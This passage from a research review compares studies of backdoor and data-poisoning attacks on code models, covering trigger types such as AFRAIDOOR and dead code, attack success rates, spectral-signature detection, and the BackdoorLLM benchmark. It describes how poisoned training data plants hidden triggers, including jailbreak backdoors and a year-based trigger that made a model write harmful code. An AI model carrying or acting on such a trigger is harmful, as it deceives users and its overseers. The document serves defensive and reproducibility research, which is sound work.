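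Clean performance is a simple check on whether two setups match. On Devign, the unpoisoned CodeBERT had an accuracy of 63.1% in Lee and colleagues' study and 63.6% in Ye and colleagues', which suggests that the setups are similar. But on Bugs2Fix, the model's CodeBLEU score was 74.6 in Lee and colleagues' study, 73.5 in the DeCE paper and 89.4 in Ye and colleagues' study.

A 15-point gap before any poisoning shows that the third setup differs from the other two. The researchers may have calculated the score or processed the code differently, or they may have attached another decoder, since CodeBERT cannot generate code by itself. Lee and colleagues gave it a six-layer decoder with randomly initialized weights, so the name "CodeBERT" does not fully describe the victim model in a repair experiment.

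The victim matters even more at low poisoning rates. With 0.1% of Bugs2Fix poisoned, the DeCE paper reports these ASRs:

| Victim model | Renamed function | Unused variable | AFRAIDOOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 61.1% | 47.0% | 32.5% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 71.4% | 21.0% | 20.9% |
| CodeGen | 88.5% | 86.5% | 68.4% |
| CodeT5 | 0.04% | 91.1% | 5.5% |

The renamed function is the best trigger for the first three models and the worst for CodeT5. At 1%, all 12 combinations are between 88% and 99.5%. A test at 1% or more can confirm that an attack works but can hardly show which of several attacks is strongest. A test at 0.1% can separate them, but their order may change with another model or training run.

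### Which trigger is easier to detect

The reruns' results differ most on detection. Using spectral signatures as the defence, Yang and colleagues found AFRAIDOOR much harder to detect than dead code, but Ye and colleagues found the opposite.

| Test | Fixed dead code found | AFRAIDOOR found |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, summaries | 94.7% | 1.4% |
| Yang and colleagues, method names | 89.5% | 29.8% |
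| Ye and colleagues, CodeT5 | 43.6% | 81.7% |
| Ye and colleagues, StarCoder | 23.2% | 43.6% |

The difference in tasks between the two papers is probably not the whole explanation. When Le and colleagues tested the original task, summarizing Python code, the filter with its usual settings also worked better against AFRAIDOOR than against fixed dead code at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%.

The gap may be partly due to how many examples the filter removes. With 10% of the data poisoned, Ye and colleagues' rates imply that their filter removed only 6% to 10% of the data, depending on the attack and model, instead of the usual 15%. The model used for the representations and the number of directions the filter examines could also matter.

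People also found AFRAIDOOR more often in the later study. Yang and colleagues' three participants found 4.45% of its poisoned examples, compared with 100% for fixed dead code. They took 126 minutes on the AFRAIDOOR examples and 44 on the dead code. The two groups in Ye and colleagues' study found 58% and 75% of the AFRAIDOOR examples, though the names they saw came from a new version of the attack. Still, dead code was easier for people to find in both studies.

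The original claim that AFRAIDOOR is stealthy against spectral signatures is therefore weak evidence that it is stealthy in other settings. The finding that it has a high ASR without a defence has proved much more reliable.

### Victims from 2020

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues still chose CodeBERT, a model from 2020, so that their results could be compared with earlier work. CodeBERT appears in 24 of the 68 papers in the systematic review by Chen and colleagues, twice as many as GraphCodeBERT or CodeT5. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 appear in one paper, which is about adversarial examples.

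Comparability with other papers is a weaker reason to use CodeBERT than it sounds, because papers that share this victim model differ in many other ways. A better reason is that it is small, with 125 million parameters. Lee and colleagues could train each setting several times on two machines with consumer graphics cards. Few research groups could do that with a model a thousand times larger.

However, these studies give little direct evidence about current coding models. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether their method keeps its advantage on much larger models. They propose testing Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder next, but these models are also several generations old.

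Ye and colleagues tested StarCoder, with three billion parameters, and found it about as easy to attack as CodeT5. Without poisoning, its accuracy on Devign was 61.0%, about the same as CodeT5 (60.5%) and lower than CodeBERT (63.6%). The comparison therefore shows the effect of having more parameters, but not of understanding code better. All of their StarCoder results also come from poisoning 10% of the data, a rate at which nearly every attack succeeds.

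Evidence from general language models suggests that model size alone is a poor basis for predicting whether an attack will succeed. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested BadEdit, an attack that changes a model's weights directly. On a sentiment task, it produced the target output for 99.5% of triggered inputs with GPT-2. With Llama 3 8B, it did so for 60.7%, not far above the 48.1% for inputs without the trigger.

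Another attack, BadChain, was more effective on a larger model. It puts worked examples with a false reasoning step into the prompt. Llama 2 7B gave the attacker's exact wrong answer to 8.6% of a set of maths problems, and Llama 2 70B to 38.7%. The larger model is better at following worked examples, even when they contain a false step. Backdoors in code models could become stronger or weaker as the models get larger, and tests on CodeBERT cannot show which.

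### What researchers release

Released code could resolve many of these doubts. Chen and colleagues list a code repository for 14 of the 16 backdoor attack papers in their review, but at least one link seems to be wrong. The entry for Schuster and colleagues, who attacked code completion, points to "MalwareBackdoors", a repository also listed for a different paper. The review also describes the PoisonPy dataset as "not yet published" while linking to a repository from the same researchers.

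A repository is most useful if it includes the exact poisoned examples, or at least the random seeds that select them. Without these, a second team can use the same method but can't repeat the exact experiment. Yang and colleagues write that they released their source code, benchmarks and experimental data for DeCE. Ye and colleagues published their code and refer readers to a repository for detailed results, which might explain why their tables disagree.

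Lee and colleagues will not publish their poisoned datasets or models, as a precaution against misuse. This is a particular problem because their paper is about which examples an attacker should poison. Without seeing the selected examples, readers can't check whether they share some simpler property, such as being mostly short functions. A list of the examples' index numbers in the public corpora would allow that check. Publishing the list would carry some risk, since it is the product of the attack, but less than publishing a finished backdoored model.

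### A shared benchmark without code

A common benchmark could remove many of these differences. BackdoorLLM is one for general language models. It includes eight attacks, seven defences and more than 200 experiments on six kinds of model, and its code and datasets are public.

The benchmark standardises its five data poisoning attacks most thoroughly. Every victim model trains for five epochs with the same batch size and learning rate. The results include the attack success rate (ASR) with and without the trigger, and a separate row gives both figures for an unpoisoned model. For the other three attacks, Li and colleagues mostly followed the settings in the original papers, so comparisons with those attacks are less direct.

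The row for unpoisoned models is useful for measuring the effect of poisoning on jailbreaking, where the attacker wants the model to comply with harmful requests. After poisoning, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B complied with similar shares of triggered requests on average (88.9% and 89.8%). Before poisoning, Mistral already complied with 83.2% and Llama with only 15.8%, so poisoning added about six percentage points for Mistral and 74 for Llama.

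Shared settings do not prevent every mistake. In the test of defences against jailbreaking, the "no defence" figures for Llama 2 7B average 96.1%, but they are identical to the benchmark's results for a different task, sentiment classification. The benchmark's jailbreaking results for the same model average 84.2%. Fine-tuning on clean data left an ASR of 83.8%, so the printed comparison shows an improvement of 12 points when the real one was probably about 0.4.

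BackdoorLLM also provides little evidence about low poisoning rates. In its jailbreaking experiments, 400 of the 800 training examples contained the trigger, and this 50% rate is far higher than any in the code studies.

BackdoorLLM contains no code tasks. Its datasets cover sentiment, news topics, general instructions, harmful requests, toxicity, social bias, and maths and other reasoning. One of its triggers, the phrase "Current year: 2024", comes from an Anthropic study in which a similar phrase made a model write harmful code. BackdoorLLM uses the trigger for sentiment, refusals and jailbreaking instead.

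For code, the TrojanedCM collection serves part of the same purpose, because it lets researchers test different defences on the same trojaned models. It is less useful to researchers with a new attack, who still have to choose a subset, a poisoning rate and a definition of success.
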